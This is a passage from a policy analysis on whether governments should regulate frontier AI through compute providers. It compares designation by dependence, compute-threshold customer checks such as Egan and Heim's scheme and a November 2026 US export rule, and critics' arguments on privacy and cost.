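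DORA requires financial firms to keep registers of their technology contracts. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that the authorities used these registers to make the 2025 list of critical providers. An AI law would need to create an equivalent register for developers, showing which provider hosts which work and what the developer would do if it lost the site. Designating providers by dependence therefore requires some authority over developers as well, which weakens the idea that a government could regulate only the few providers.

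The data would also go out of date quickly. The delegated regulation allows the authorities to rely on information from up to 31 December of the year before the assessment. An AI regulator using end-of-2025 contract data in autumn 2026 would have missed SpaceX's agreement with Anthropic. Having developers report large new contracts within days of signing would solve most of this problem at little cost.

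To estimate how long a move would take, the regulator would have to add up the time the developer needs to find enough chips, agree a contract, transfer its data and test the new cluster. A developer moving from Amazon's Trainium chips to Nvidia's would also need time to adapt and retune its training software. DORA's phrase "highly difficult" sets no period for a move, but an AI law could set one, such as six months.

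Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX will soon allow either side to leave on 90 days' notice. If Anthropic could replace Colossus 1 within that time, it would not seriously depend on SpaceX. But if a replacement took nine months, Anthropic would face a six-month gap, even though its contract let it leave freely.

A developer can have several suppliers and still be unable to replace any of them. Anthropic rents from at least four companies. It can lose one and continue if it has spare machines at the other three, but if it is using every chip at all four, any loss means less training or slower service. The regulator therefore needs to know how much unused capacity the developer and the other providers have, which a list of suppliers doesn't show.

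### The residual supply index

Electricity regulators have a simple way to measure whether a market can do without one supplier. Power is expensive to store, so supply has to match demand from moment to moment. On a hot afternoon when most plants are already running, even a medium-sized generator can become indispensable. The residual supply index compares demand with the capacity that would remain if one firm withdrew:

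Residual supply index = (total capacity − the firm's capacity) ÷ demand

The firm is indispensable if the index is below 1, because the other firms together can meet demand only when it is 1 or more.

Suppose that AI compute providers have 100 units of capacity, customers want 90, and one provider owns 15. Without that provider, 85 units remain, which is 0.94 of demand (85 ÷ 90). Few competition authorities would regard its 15% share of capacity as dominant, but customers cannot get all the compute they want without it. In general, a provider is indispensable whenever its capacity exceeds the market's spare capacity, which is 10 units in this example.

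Now suppose the same invented market has six providers: one with 40 units, two with 15 each and three with 10 each. The table gives each provider's index at different levels of demand.

| Provider's capacity | Demand of 80 | Demand of 90 | Demand of 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 15 | 1.06 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 1.13 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

At a demand of 80, only the largest provider is indispensable. At 90, three are, and at 95, all six are, even though each provider's capacity and market share stay the same. This sensitivity to demand is the index's main attraction, because dependence increases when spare capacity runs out.

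In a shortage, the index identifies every provider as indispensable, so it no longer helps a regulator choose among them. If demand reaches 100, even a provider with a single unit scores 0.99. The AI market has shown signs of tight supply. Even Google, the largest owner of AI compute, has agreed to rent chips from SpaceX. The contract suggests that owning a huge amount of compute does not guarantee having spare machines, but it doesn't prove a general shortage, since Google may have wanted those particular chips or earlier delivery.

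A regulator could set a lower cut-off. At 0.8, for example, only the 40-unit provider would qualify at any of the three levels of demand. The regulator could also require a firm to stay below 1 for a whole year, so that firms did not join and leave the list with every large order. Either rule would make the list more stable but would omit firms that customers depend on in the meantime.

Self-supply also changes the result. Suppose the 40-unit firm in the example is a developer that uses 30 units itself and rents out none. Outside customers then account for 60 of the 90 units of demand, and the five providers that serve them have exactly 60 units. A 15-unit provider's index is now 45 ÷ 60, or 0.75, instead of 0.94. The 10 spare units in the original example all belong to the developer, which does not rent them out. DORA addresses a similar issue by excluding suppliers that serve only their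 own corporate group. An AI regulator that copied this exclusion would leave Google's supply to Google DeepMind outside the regime, even though it could count Google's rentals to Anthropic.

The index can also miss dependence because it adds up capacity in different places. At a demand of 80, the market has 20 spare units and a 15-unit provider scores 1.06, so it appears replaceable. But if the other five providers have 4 free units each, none can take over a training run that needs 12 units on one site. Electricity from several plants can flow through the same grid, but chips in distant data centres are much harder to combine for one run. A usable index for AI would count only blocks of capacity that are large enough for the job and whose chips can run the developer's software.

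Finally, demand for training is more flexible than demand for electricity. A developer can postpone a training run for three months, at a commercial cost, and most developers would buy more compute if it were cheaper. The regulator would have to decide whether "demand" means the chips customers have already contracted for, the orders providers have turned away, or all the compute developers would like at current prices. The broadest definition would make almost every provider look indispensable.

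### Preventing outages and overseeing customers

One objection to using financial regulation as the model is that DORA and the UK regime exist to keep services running, whereas know-your-customer (KYC) checks and training-run reports concern what customers do with those services. A cloud company with excellent backups and no outages could still host a dangerous training run.

In finance, the duties tied to designation concern resilience. European supervisors assess whether a designated supplier manages its technology risks well enough to keep serving financial firms. In the UK, designated companies must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents, according to Verdict's *UK to regulate major cloud firms to boost financial system resilience*. When these authorities address AI, they are still mainly concerned with the safety of the financial system. In their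 statement on frontier AI of 31 July 2026, the European authorities told financial firms how to manage the risks from such models but placed no new legal duties on the suppliers, as Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* explains. The Treasury Committee has said that the UK may later need to designate particular AI firms, but it was worried that the country would be vulnerable if a major provider failed, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026).

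Regulators also could not simply add new duties to the existing designations. The UK authorities oversee only the services that are systemic to finance, not the rest of the company. Under DORA, the lead European authority reviews a designated supplier's risk management and makes recommendations, according to Libnanews' *Banks*. Neither arrangement would give officials a reason to examine what Anthropic trains at Amazon's campus in Indiana.

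A new statute could still borrow the method of choosing companies, but its supporters would have to explain why a provider's replaceability should matter for duties unrelated to outages.

Their best reply is that a provider can insist on answers from a developer that cannot easily leave. Supporters of a market-power test rely on the same leverage, but replaceability measures it more directly than market power does. SpaceX can question the tenant of Colossus 1 closely if that tenant would need nine months to find another site, whatever SpaceX's share of the cloud market.

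The same dependence makes a regulator's mistakes more harmful. A customer wrongly suspended on a regulator's order can move and lose a few days if the provider is replaceable, but may lose months of work if it is not. A law that used dependence to enforce its rules would need a fast appeal for developers, as well as the right to be heard that DORA and the UK regime give to suppliers.

Financial supervisors also have a different aim, which is for banks to be able to cope without any one supplier. The European Central Bank's priorities for 2027–29 include reviewing banks' reliance on cloud companies and their ability to maintain or restore critical functions if a supplier can no longer provide them. An AI regulator that used developers' dependence on compute providers to make developers cooperate would lose some leverage if developers made similar preparations, although AI services would become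 more reliable.

The leverage argument is also weakest for the customers that a regulator knows least about. Anthropic and OpenAI are already well known to their providers, and they need clusters that few companies can supply. An unknown customer with a smaller project has more choice. In the invented market with a demand of 90, the regulator would designate the providers with 40, 15 and 15 units. It would leave out the three 10-unit providers because the market could just meet demand without any one of them. Together, though, those three would have 30 units, and a customer that wanted 8 units without being questioned could outbid one of their existing tenants. A regulator can use the residual supply index to identify a provider that ordinary customers need, but not to predict where a customer that wants to avoid scrutiny would go. To close that gap, the law would have to require the smaller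 providers to do at least an identity check too.

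## The case for duties on every provider above a compute threshold

A compute threshold would cover many of the small providers that designation leaves out. Any provider supplying more than a set amount of compute would automatically have the duties, whatever its market share.

The main argument for a threshold is that a model's danger doesn't depend on who owned the chips it was trained on. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP can produce the same model in a small company's data centre as in Amazon's. A threshold can also take effect quickly. A law based on capacity could have bound SpaceX as soon as it handed over Colossus 1, without an investigation like the European Commission's. Every provider above the threshold would also have to ask the same questions, so a developer could not avoid them by switching from one such provider to another, at least within the same country.

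A legislature would still have to decide what to count. It could count a provider's chips, measured in total processing performance (TPP), or the FLOP used in one customer's job. It could also count the compute a provider supplies to a particular group of customers, as a US rule has done since November 2026.

### Egan and Heim's customer checks

Before any government adopted know-your-customer (KYC) rules for AI, Egan and Heim (2023) set out a detailed design in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They proposed that the US government require checks on any customer whose computing passed a set FLOP total, and suggested initially setting that total at the amount used to train the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4.

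Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they can calculate the most computing a customer could have done. An H100 performs about 7 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations in an hour at its rated 8-bit speed, so a customer would need at least 2.8 million H100-hours to reach the 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP that Belfield gives for GPT-4.

A provider cannot always tell at the start how much a customer will use, so the design includes warnings at points such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. Egan and Heim expected few surprises. Most customers would use far less than the threshold or far more, and an order for thousands of chips usually goes through a sales team. For a customer near or above the threshold, the provider would:

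1. Collect the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered address and tax number, and the names of its directors, senior managers and board members.
2. Identify the key staff and every beneficial owner, meaning anyone who has substantial control of the company or owns at least 25% of it. The provider would record each person's name, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and official identity number.
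3. Check these details against government registries at home and abroad.
4. Ask in general terms what the computing is for, and investigate anyone to whom the customer sublets it.
5. Watch for changes, such as a customer that said it would run a finished model but whose usage looks like training.
6. Report customers that match a "high-risk" profile to the government.
7. Refuse or withdraw service where the rules require it, and keep records of both approvals and refusals.

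The government would write the high-risk profiles. Possible warning signs include a name on a sanctions list, directors who work with research institutes in a country of concern, large data transfers to such a country, and funding from an unclear source. Another sign is a request for much more compute than the leading models need. An American start-up with American owners could make such a request, so the design could alert officials to a risky project with no foreign connection.

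Most checks would end in a record or a report, and refusal would be rare. The government could order a provider to pause or stop serving a customer that broke the scheme's rules. Egan and Heim also wanted export rules to require a licence for above-threshold service to organisations on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that face special export restrictions. They opposed a ban on all Chinese cloud customers. A provider can cut off rented compute at any time, whereas nobody can recall an exported chip, and a complete ban might push Chinese companies towards suppliers outside American control.

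If the threshold is public, customers can also work out how to avoid it. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some customers split their money into smaller deposits, a practice called structuring. An AI developer could similarly divide a project among several providers. The providers could detect this by comparing customer lists, but US antitrust law may restrict such exchanges between competitors, even when the threshold selects providers without using competition law. Egan and Heim therefore asked the competition authorities for guidance, and suggested cryptographic methods that let companies find shared customers without revealing the others.

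Egan and Heim expected the scheme to affect only a few American providers, and named Azure, Google Cloud, Nvidia, AWS and Oracle as having the resources to comply. That estimate depended on a high threshold. They wrote that the compute needed for training was doubling every six to twelve months. At that pace, the largest runs would grow between 8-fold and 64-fold in three years, and a threshold fixed at GPT-4's level would soon cover many ordinary projects. Egan and Heim wanted the government to review the threshold regularly. It might have to fall, though, if better algorithms let developers build equally dangerous models with less compute.

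They also suggested combining their scheme with a light identity check on every cloud customer. This would cover customers of the small providers that designation leaves out, without requiring a full investigation of everyone who rents a few chips.

### The 2023 order and the 2024 proposal

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, set interim thresholds for models and hardware. A developer had to report to the government if it was training a potentially dangerous general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Any company that acquired or held a single-site cluster with fast networking, capable of more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, had to report the cluster's location and capacity. Reaching that threshold takes about 50,500 H100 chips at their rated 8-bit speed.

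The hardware duty was close to a universal duty on compute owners above a threshold. It applied to companies that used their own clusters and to those that rented them out, regardless of market share. But a report on a cluster does not identify its customers, so the order also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report large training runs by foreign customers. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which ended the reporting duties.

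The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) has no size threshold for identity checks. It would require every American company that rents out computing infrastructure, for AI or any other purpose, to have a written programme for these checks, suited to its size and risks.

The provider would first establish whether the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons. If they were, the rule would require nothing more. Otherwise, the provider would need the customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and the IP addresses used to reach the account. It would have to verify the customer's identity before opening the account and keep the records for two years after the account closed or was last active. Its programme would have to set out when the provider would refuse, restrict or close an account if it could not verify the customer.

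Foreign resellers would have to make the same checks. If an American provider knew that a reseller had not fixed a problem, it would have 30 days to drop that reseller. The Commerce Department could exempt companies from the identity checks if they had good programmes against abuse, but it could not exempt them from reporting training runs.

A provider would have to file a training-run report within 15 days of a transaction that could lead a foreign customer to train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity, or within 15 days of learning of one. The report would include:

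- the customer's identity and owners
- the estimated number of operations
- the expected start and finish dates
- the type of chip
- how the customer protects the finished model from theft, and any serious security failures in the previous four years.

The 15 days would usually start from the agreement, so officials might learn of a run before it began. The proposal contains no FLOP figure and leaves the technical conditions to later notices. This would make the threshold easy to update, but it leaves companies unsure whom the duty would cover.

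Some of its examples answer questions that would also arise under a designation law. An American company that invests in a foreign developer and pays partly in cloud credits must report the deal if it has reason to believe the developer will use the credits for a covered model. A company that trains a model on machines it keeps in someone else's building must report, but the building's owner need not, so a data-centre landlord such as Equinix would not have to report on computing it does not run.

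AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed. The revocation of the 2023 order removed the main basis for the training-run reports. The identity checks also rest on an order that President Trump issued in January 2021, so the department could in principle finalize them without the reporting requirement.

### The November 2026 rule

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent those chips in other countries. On 15 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, announced a rule intended to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

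It is an interim final rule, so it applies before the agency has considered public comments. It took effect on 19 November, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers that contain them, to any foreign data centre that the exporter knows is providing, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies from Macau or countries under a US arms embargo. BIS adds up the TPP of all the chips involved. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) counts 22 embargoed countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, so the rule covers a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group.

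Export law also treats exporters as knowing a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it is true. BIS will judge each licence application individually.

The trigger is easy to convert into chips. Dividing 12,000,000 by the H100's TPP of 15,832 gives 757.96, so 757 H100s fall just below the trigger and 758 exceed it. The rule does not give hardware equivalents, but The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) made the same calculation for several products:

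| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack (72 chips) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

This is a low threshold for frontier training. Even at full rated speed, 758 H100s would take about five months to perform the 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations used for GPT-4, and just over two years to perform 10<sup>26</sup>. The threshold is also less than half the 26,900,000 TPP a year that each customer could have received without a licence under the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration published in January 2025. The Trump administration never enforced it, and the new rule formally abolishes it.

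The trigger depends on how much compute the listed companies receive, regardless of the data centre's size. A site with 100,000 H100s stays below it if Chinese companies rent only 700 of them, while a site with 1,000 exceeds it if they rent them all. Law firms differ slightly in how they describe the count. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to the access that covered companies receive, which suggests adding their compute together, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to compute supplied to "a" company. A data centre with ten Chinese customers that each rent 100 H100s would exceed the trigger only if their compute were added together.

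BIS also adds up access across linked data centres, meaning sites that share resources and workloads as a single system, even if they are connected only digitally. An operator that supplies a Chinese company with 400 H100s in Malaysia and 400 in Thailand through one linked system therefore exceeds the trigger. But if the company rents 700 from each of two unconnected operators, neither appears to exceed it. This is the structuring problem that Egan and Heim identified, and the rule has no shared register that would reveal it.

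A separate control from 2023 could cover smaller sites. BIS now interprets it as applying when a company from a listed country uses more than half of a data centre's total compute. Under that interpretation, a Chinese company using 300 of a site's 500 H100s could bring the site under the control, even though 300 is well below 758.

### Who must check whom

The new rule requires a chip seller to ask a foreign data centre about its know-your-customer checks and to be able to give the answers to BIS. Those checks must show whether anyone from a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of the data centre's customers. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, officials presume that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before the sale, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant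 Computing Power* (2026) explains.

The checks sometimes have to go beyond the direct customer. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that the rule also covers a customer from an unlisted country that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. A data centre operator in Norway may therefore need to know whom a British developer is working for as well as who owns it.

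After delivery, the data centre operator has its own duty. If it starts to supply Chinese companies with more than the permitted amount, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs a licence, even if the operator had no part in importing the chips. A seller that delivers the hardware without a licence must warn buyers about this, according to another article in The National Law Review (2026). WilmerHale found no exemption for foreign data centres run by American companies.

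This arrangement gives Nvidia a supervisory role it did not have at Colossus 1, because it can withhold the next delivery from a foreign data centre whose operator will not answer. The threat works because few other companies make comparable chips. The rule applies to a seller or data centre of any size, but its enforcement benefits from Nvidia's strong market position.

Data centres that were already supplying "significant" compute to companies from listed countries have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain, not just apply for, a licence if they want to continue. An operator that misses the deadline may face future export restrictions. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not define "significant" for this purpose, although BIS seems to have the 12,000,000 figure in mind. WilmerHale also notes that the rule does not identify which existing prohibition the licence would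 lift.

The rule's main exception is for commercial recommender systems, which online shops or social networks use only to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. The data centre may supply more than 12,000,000 TPP for this purpose without a licence if the exporter files a report with BIS. A system that generates new content does not qualify. To rely on the exception, companies need to know what the customer does with the chips, which they cannot learn from chip-hours alone.

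The rule also requires a licence for most advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. Shipments to American-owned companies are exempt if the supplier reports them every month. Holland & Knight adds the United Arab Emirates, with a different exemption, but the other law firms list only the first five countries.

### The dispute over legal authority

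The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS power over exports of goods, software and technology, but a company that rents out computing time sends its customer none of these. Earlier BIS guidance, quoted by WilmerHale, advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside the export regulations. BIS now describes the new control as a "logical extension of existing controls", according to a TechCrunch report relayed by The Vanguard USA.

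BIS has long been able to refuse an export because of how the buyer will use it, so its argument is stronger when a chip is crossing a border than when an operator signs a Chinese customer for chips that are already installed. BIS calls the second case a "transfer", even though the chips don't move and their owner doesn't change.

In 2025, BIS said that it would not enforce restrictions on renting data centres to China, according to The National Law Review. It now maintains that the 2023 control always covered data centres whose main user came from a listed country, and it advises companies that violated the control to report themselves. That claim is also open to challenge, and a company that relied on the 2025 statement would have a reasonable complaint if BIS penalised it.

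Congress could settle the question of authority. The House of Representatives has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to controlled equipment that could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). BIS had urged Congress to pass the bill, which suggests the agency once thought it needed the extra power. The bill had not become law by 18 November 2026.

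The Cloud Security Act takes a milder approach. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced it on 26 June 2026, according to IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). The bill would let cloud companies tell the Commerce Department when they suspect that customers linked to US adversaries are misusing their services. Existing law restricts what providers can disclose about customers, so even a willing provider may hesitate to report them. Moolenaar said the bill would require companies to verify their users' identities, but the sponsors' description of it covers only voluntary reports.

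In early December, congressional leaders cleared three chip bills for the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The Remote Access Security Act and the Cloud Security Act were not among them, and both will lapse when the new Congress opens on 3 January 2027 unless they become law first. The defence bill may still help BIS, because one of the three measures, the AI Overwatch Act, gained White House provisions on Chinese access through overseas data centres, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

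### What the rule leaves out

The November rule shows that a government can require customer checks based on a compute threshold without defining a market or naming providers, but it is not a general AI safety law. If a British developer with no links to the listed countries rents 50,000 H100s in Norway, the supplier must establish that there are no such links. The rule then requires neither a licence nor a notice about the training run, so officials would not learn how large the run was or whether the developer had tested the model for dangerous abilities.

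The rule also excludes data centres in the United States, such as Colossus 1 and Project Rainier, because chips installed there have not left the country. The 2024 proposal would cover American sites, but only for foreign customers. Neither instrument would therefore require a provider to report Anthropic's training at either site, even though Egan and Heim wanted officials to know about this kind of frontier development.

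A general safety law could keep the November rule's method but remove its list of countries. Providers would check every customer above the threshold and report large training runs, whatever the customer's nationality. The threshold would probably have to be much higher, since 758 H100s are enough to concern an export-control agency but far too few to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. Objections about privacy and cost would also grow once the checks covered domestic customers.

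### Supervising many small firms

Supporters of designation can reply that a universal duty is only as effective as its enforcement. About 29% of the world's AI compute belongs to owners outside the five largest. If the same share of Nvidia's 13 million H100-equivalents were divided into clusters of 758, there would be almost 5,000 clusters. The real number of providers is much smaller because many own larger clusters, but a law that covered every provider with at least 758 H100s could still apply to many firms with few compliance staff.

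Egan and Heim recount that US regulators failed to enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply only after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston. A new AI regulator could also enforce its rules too weakly if it spread its inspectors over hundreds of providers and visited each one only every few years. A customer with something to hide would look for the provider with the weakest checks, much as it would look for an undesignated provider if only some were designated.

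The November rule eases this problem by making chip sellers question the data centres. BIS can concentrate on a few sellers, who then deal with far more buyers. But the seller profits from the sale and usually has to rely on what the data centre says about its customers. Senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive in early December about the company's own compliance with export controls.

The regulator could instead raise the threshold to, say, 100,000 H100s. Only a few companies would then have duties, and inspectors could learn how each one worked. Small providers would again be free of checks. Egan and Heim's two levels avoid that by keeping a basic identity check for everyone, but the regulator would still have to decide which providers to inspect regularly. Supporters of designation could fairly argue that this amounts to choosing a short list of firms in private, without the published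 criteria, hearing and right of appeal that formal designation would give them.

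## The case against regulating through compute providers

Regulating through compute providers makes companies that rent out computers responsible for checking on their customers, whether a government designates a few providers or covers every one above a threshold. Critics would rather regulate AI developers directly. They also expect the expense, loss of privacy and lost foreign business from provider duties to outweigh the benefits. Much of their evidence comes from comments filed in April 2024 on the proposed US rule requiring cloud providers to check their customers. Some came from trade groups whose members would have had to comply.

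### What developers must already disclose

A developer knows what its model can do, how it tested the model and what went wrong. A compute provider usually knows none of this, so a government worried about dangerous models has good reason to question the developer first. Lawmakers in the EU, California and New York already take that approach.

Under the EU AI Act, officials presume that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP poses a systemic risk. Its developer must evaluate and reduce the risks and report serious incidents (Caputo 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). The European Commission can also classify a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities.

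California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, counting any later fine-tuning. It places the heaviest duties on "large" frontier developers, those whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

| Duty under SB 53 | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Publish a basic transparency report before or when releasing a new frontier model | Every frontier developer |
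| Report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone may soon die or suffer serious injury | Every frontier developer |
| Write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks | Large frontier developers |
| Summarise risk assessments, and outside evaluators' part in them, in the transparency report | Large frontier developers |
| Send the state a summary of risks from using models inside the company, normally every three months | Large frontier developers |

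A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*.

New York's RAISE Act also targets large frontier developers, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* noted while California was still debating its own bill. Registration of developers begins in November 2026 and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to WXXI News's *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* and Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (both 2026).

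Supporters of provider duties reply that all these laws depend on developers identifying themselves. If providers also reported their largest customers, officials could compare those reports with the register of developers and ask why a company was missing from it.

Providers could check the developers' figures too. Under SB 53, a developer works out for itself whether its training has passed 10<sup>26</sup> operations. California's Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions every year and must aim for ones "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer". When a developer rents its compute, the provider's record of chip-hours would be an obvious source for that check.

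SB 53 also leaves a gap that provider reports could fill. Suppose a start-up with little revenue trains a model above the threshold and uses it only inside the company. It doesn't have to write a risk framework, because its revenue is too low, or publish a transparency report, because it has released nothing. Unless the start-up has a critical incident, or an employee speaks up, California may never learn that the model exists. Investors could fund such a run. At 40% of its rated speed, an H100 would need about 35 million chip-hours to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which comes to $70 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. The legislature accepted this gap deliberately, to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and acknowledged that their models might need another law later.

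A provider's report is an independent check only if the provider and the developer are different companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent their compute, had just under half the combined total of five of the largest developers at the end of 2025. The other three mainly used chips owned by their own corporate groups. A report from Google about Google DeepMind would add little to what Google DeepMind could report itself.

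The provider must also know the facts first-hand. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, expected cloud companies to rely on customers for information about safety testing and past security breaches. A provider that only passes on customers' answers has not verified them. Its duty would be more useful if it covered only what the provider can establish itself, such as who is paying and how many chips they have used.

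### Privacy and foreign customers' trust

The proposed US rule required identity checks only for foreign customers. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, argued that providers would have to check everyone, because a foreign customer could claim to be American. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) warned that staff would have to examine identity documents from around the world, in many languages, without meeting the customer. Hackers might then target the providers to steal the scanned documents. The people the government most wanted to find would use stolen identities, hide behind shell companies or buy accounts that someone else had already verified.

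The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group for cloud, hosting and data-centre companies, added that the rule's definition of a cloud service was broad enough to cover blogging platforms and online photo storage. The coalition cited a 2023 report by the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, which advises the US president. The committee concluded that checking foreign customers' identities was unlikely to reduce abuse of American infrastructure and could cause friction with allies.

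The privacy objection is a serious argument against checking every cloud customer, but the committee was considering foreign hackers who misuse internet services, not companies training frontier models. Someone with a stolen credit card can rent a server for an afternoon, but could not rent 35 million H100-hours without negotiating a contract. If the threshold were high, the people losing privacy would mainly be a few companies' owners and senior staff, along with the companies themselves. A shell company could still hide the real customer, which is why Egan and Heim wanted providers to trace beneficial owners and look for unclear funding. The privacy objection applies fully to their other suggestion, a light identity check on every cloud customer.

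ITIF also objected that the proposed reports did not appear to fit any exception in the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, which restricts what American providers can disclose about their customers. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) cites ITIF for the view that customer checks are incompatible with privacy rules, which is stronger than ITIF's wording. The act limits what an agency can order under existing law, but Congress could add an exception.

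Changing American law would not satisfy foreign customers. ITIF feared that the rule would become "the CLOUD Act of AI reporting". The CLOUD Act of 2018 helps American courts obtain data that American companies hold overseas, and some European governments cite it as a reason to restrict US cloud companies. A foreign developer may also regard the size and timing of its next training run as a trade secret. According to Allison and Triolo, a group of French AI experts told President Macron that the American plans raised privacy and trade-secret concerns and could "reinforce American dominance". Allison and Triolo suspected that Mistral, a French AI developer with good access to Macron, had some influence on French opinion.

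ITIF expected law-abiding foreign customers to move to providers outside the United States. Companies have plenty of choice for ordinary cloud services but much less for a frontier training run, since five American companies own most of the world's AI compute. A rule with a high threshold would therefore probably drive few customers away from American providers at first. The greater danger is that, over time, foreign governments could exclude American clouds from sensitive work and pay for their own data centres, whose owners would have no duty to report to the US government.

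Allison and Triolo proposed an arrangement that would avoid much of this conflict. Each developer would report to its own government, and governments would share selected information under agreed rules. American cloud companies would only confirm that the developer had filed its notice. A French developer renting chips in Virginia would send its plans to the French government, and the provider would send the U.S. government nothing confidential. The United States would have to trust France to read the notice carefully. Allison and Triolo did not settle how to handle developers from countries that did not join.

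### What the checks would cost

The Department of Commerce (2024) estimated that its proposed rule would cost American companies between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide mainly because the department didn't know how many companies the rule would cover. It assumed 25 cloud providers for the low estimate. For the high estimate it added every telecommunications reseller in the country, which brought the total to 1,837 companies, although it thought most of the resellers did not resell cloud services. The average cost per company is roughly $11,000 in the low estimate and $93,000 in the high one.

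The department estimated that checking each new customer would take 20 minutes and cost $39, and that designing a company's programme would take 80 hours of a manager's time and no engineering time. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition objected that providers would have to rebuild their sign-up systems and store sensitive documents securely. One of its members estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million. This is a single estimate from a group that wanted the department to withdraw the rule, but the coalition was right that the official figure left out engineering costs.

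A fixed cost of this kind favours large companies. If a provider with 758 H100s spent $1 million setting up its checks, it would pay about $1,300 per chip, or 15 cents per chip-hour in the first year even if no chip was ever idle. A provider with 100,000 H100s spending the same amount would pay $10 per chip, or about a tenth of a cent per chip-hour. The larger company would probably need a more elaborate system, but not one that cost 130 times as much.

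Small providers could share the work. The proposed rule would have let resellers adopt their supplier's programme. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* described a study of how providers might use a consortium to run the anti-abuse programmes that would exempt them from identity checks. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition doubted that companies would invest in anti-abuse programmes, because the Commerce Department could withdraw an exemption at any time.

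Banks have been doing KYC checks for much longer than compute providers. The coalition cited a 2022 survey in which global banks spent between $500 and $4,500 on each review, and each took between 31 and 210 days. Nearly all the banks had at least 500 full-time staff for this work. The survey came from Fenergo, which sells software for managing these reviews and so benefits if banks think they are slow and expensive. Global banks' costs are also a poor guide to those of a small neocloud.

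These figures cover costs and staffing, not how much crime the reviews prevent. Egan and Heim's history of American bank reporting shows that banks filed many more reports after the Bank of Boston was penalized, but this does not prove that less money was laundered. The Department of Commerce also admitted it lacked the data to put a monetary value on the benefits of its cloud rule. The critics can show that KYC is expensive, but neither they nor the department has shown whether it is worth the expense.

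ITIF noted that a bank can see the content of a transaction, including who paid whom and how much, while a cloud company generally can't see the content of its customers' work. A suspicious-activity report from a cloud company would therefore usually contain less evidence than one from a bank.

The price of a review hardly matters for a frontier training run, since even $4,500 is less than 0.01% of the $70 million in the earlier example. A 210-day delay would matter far more, because a developer could fall behind competitors while it waited. The provider could avoid most of that delay by doing the review while negotiating the contract or building the site, and a law could set a deadline.

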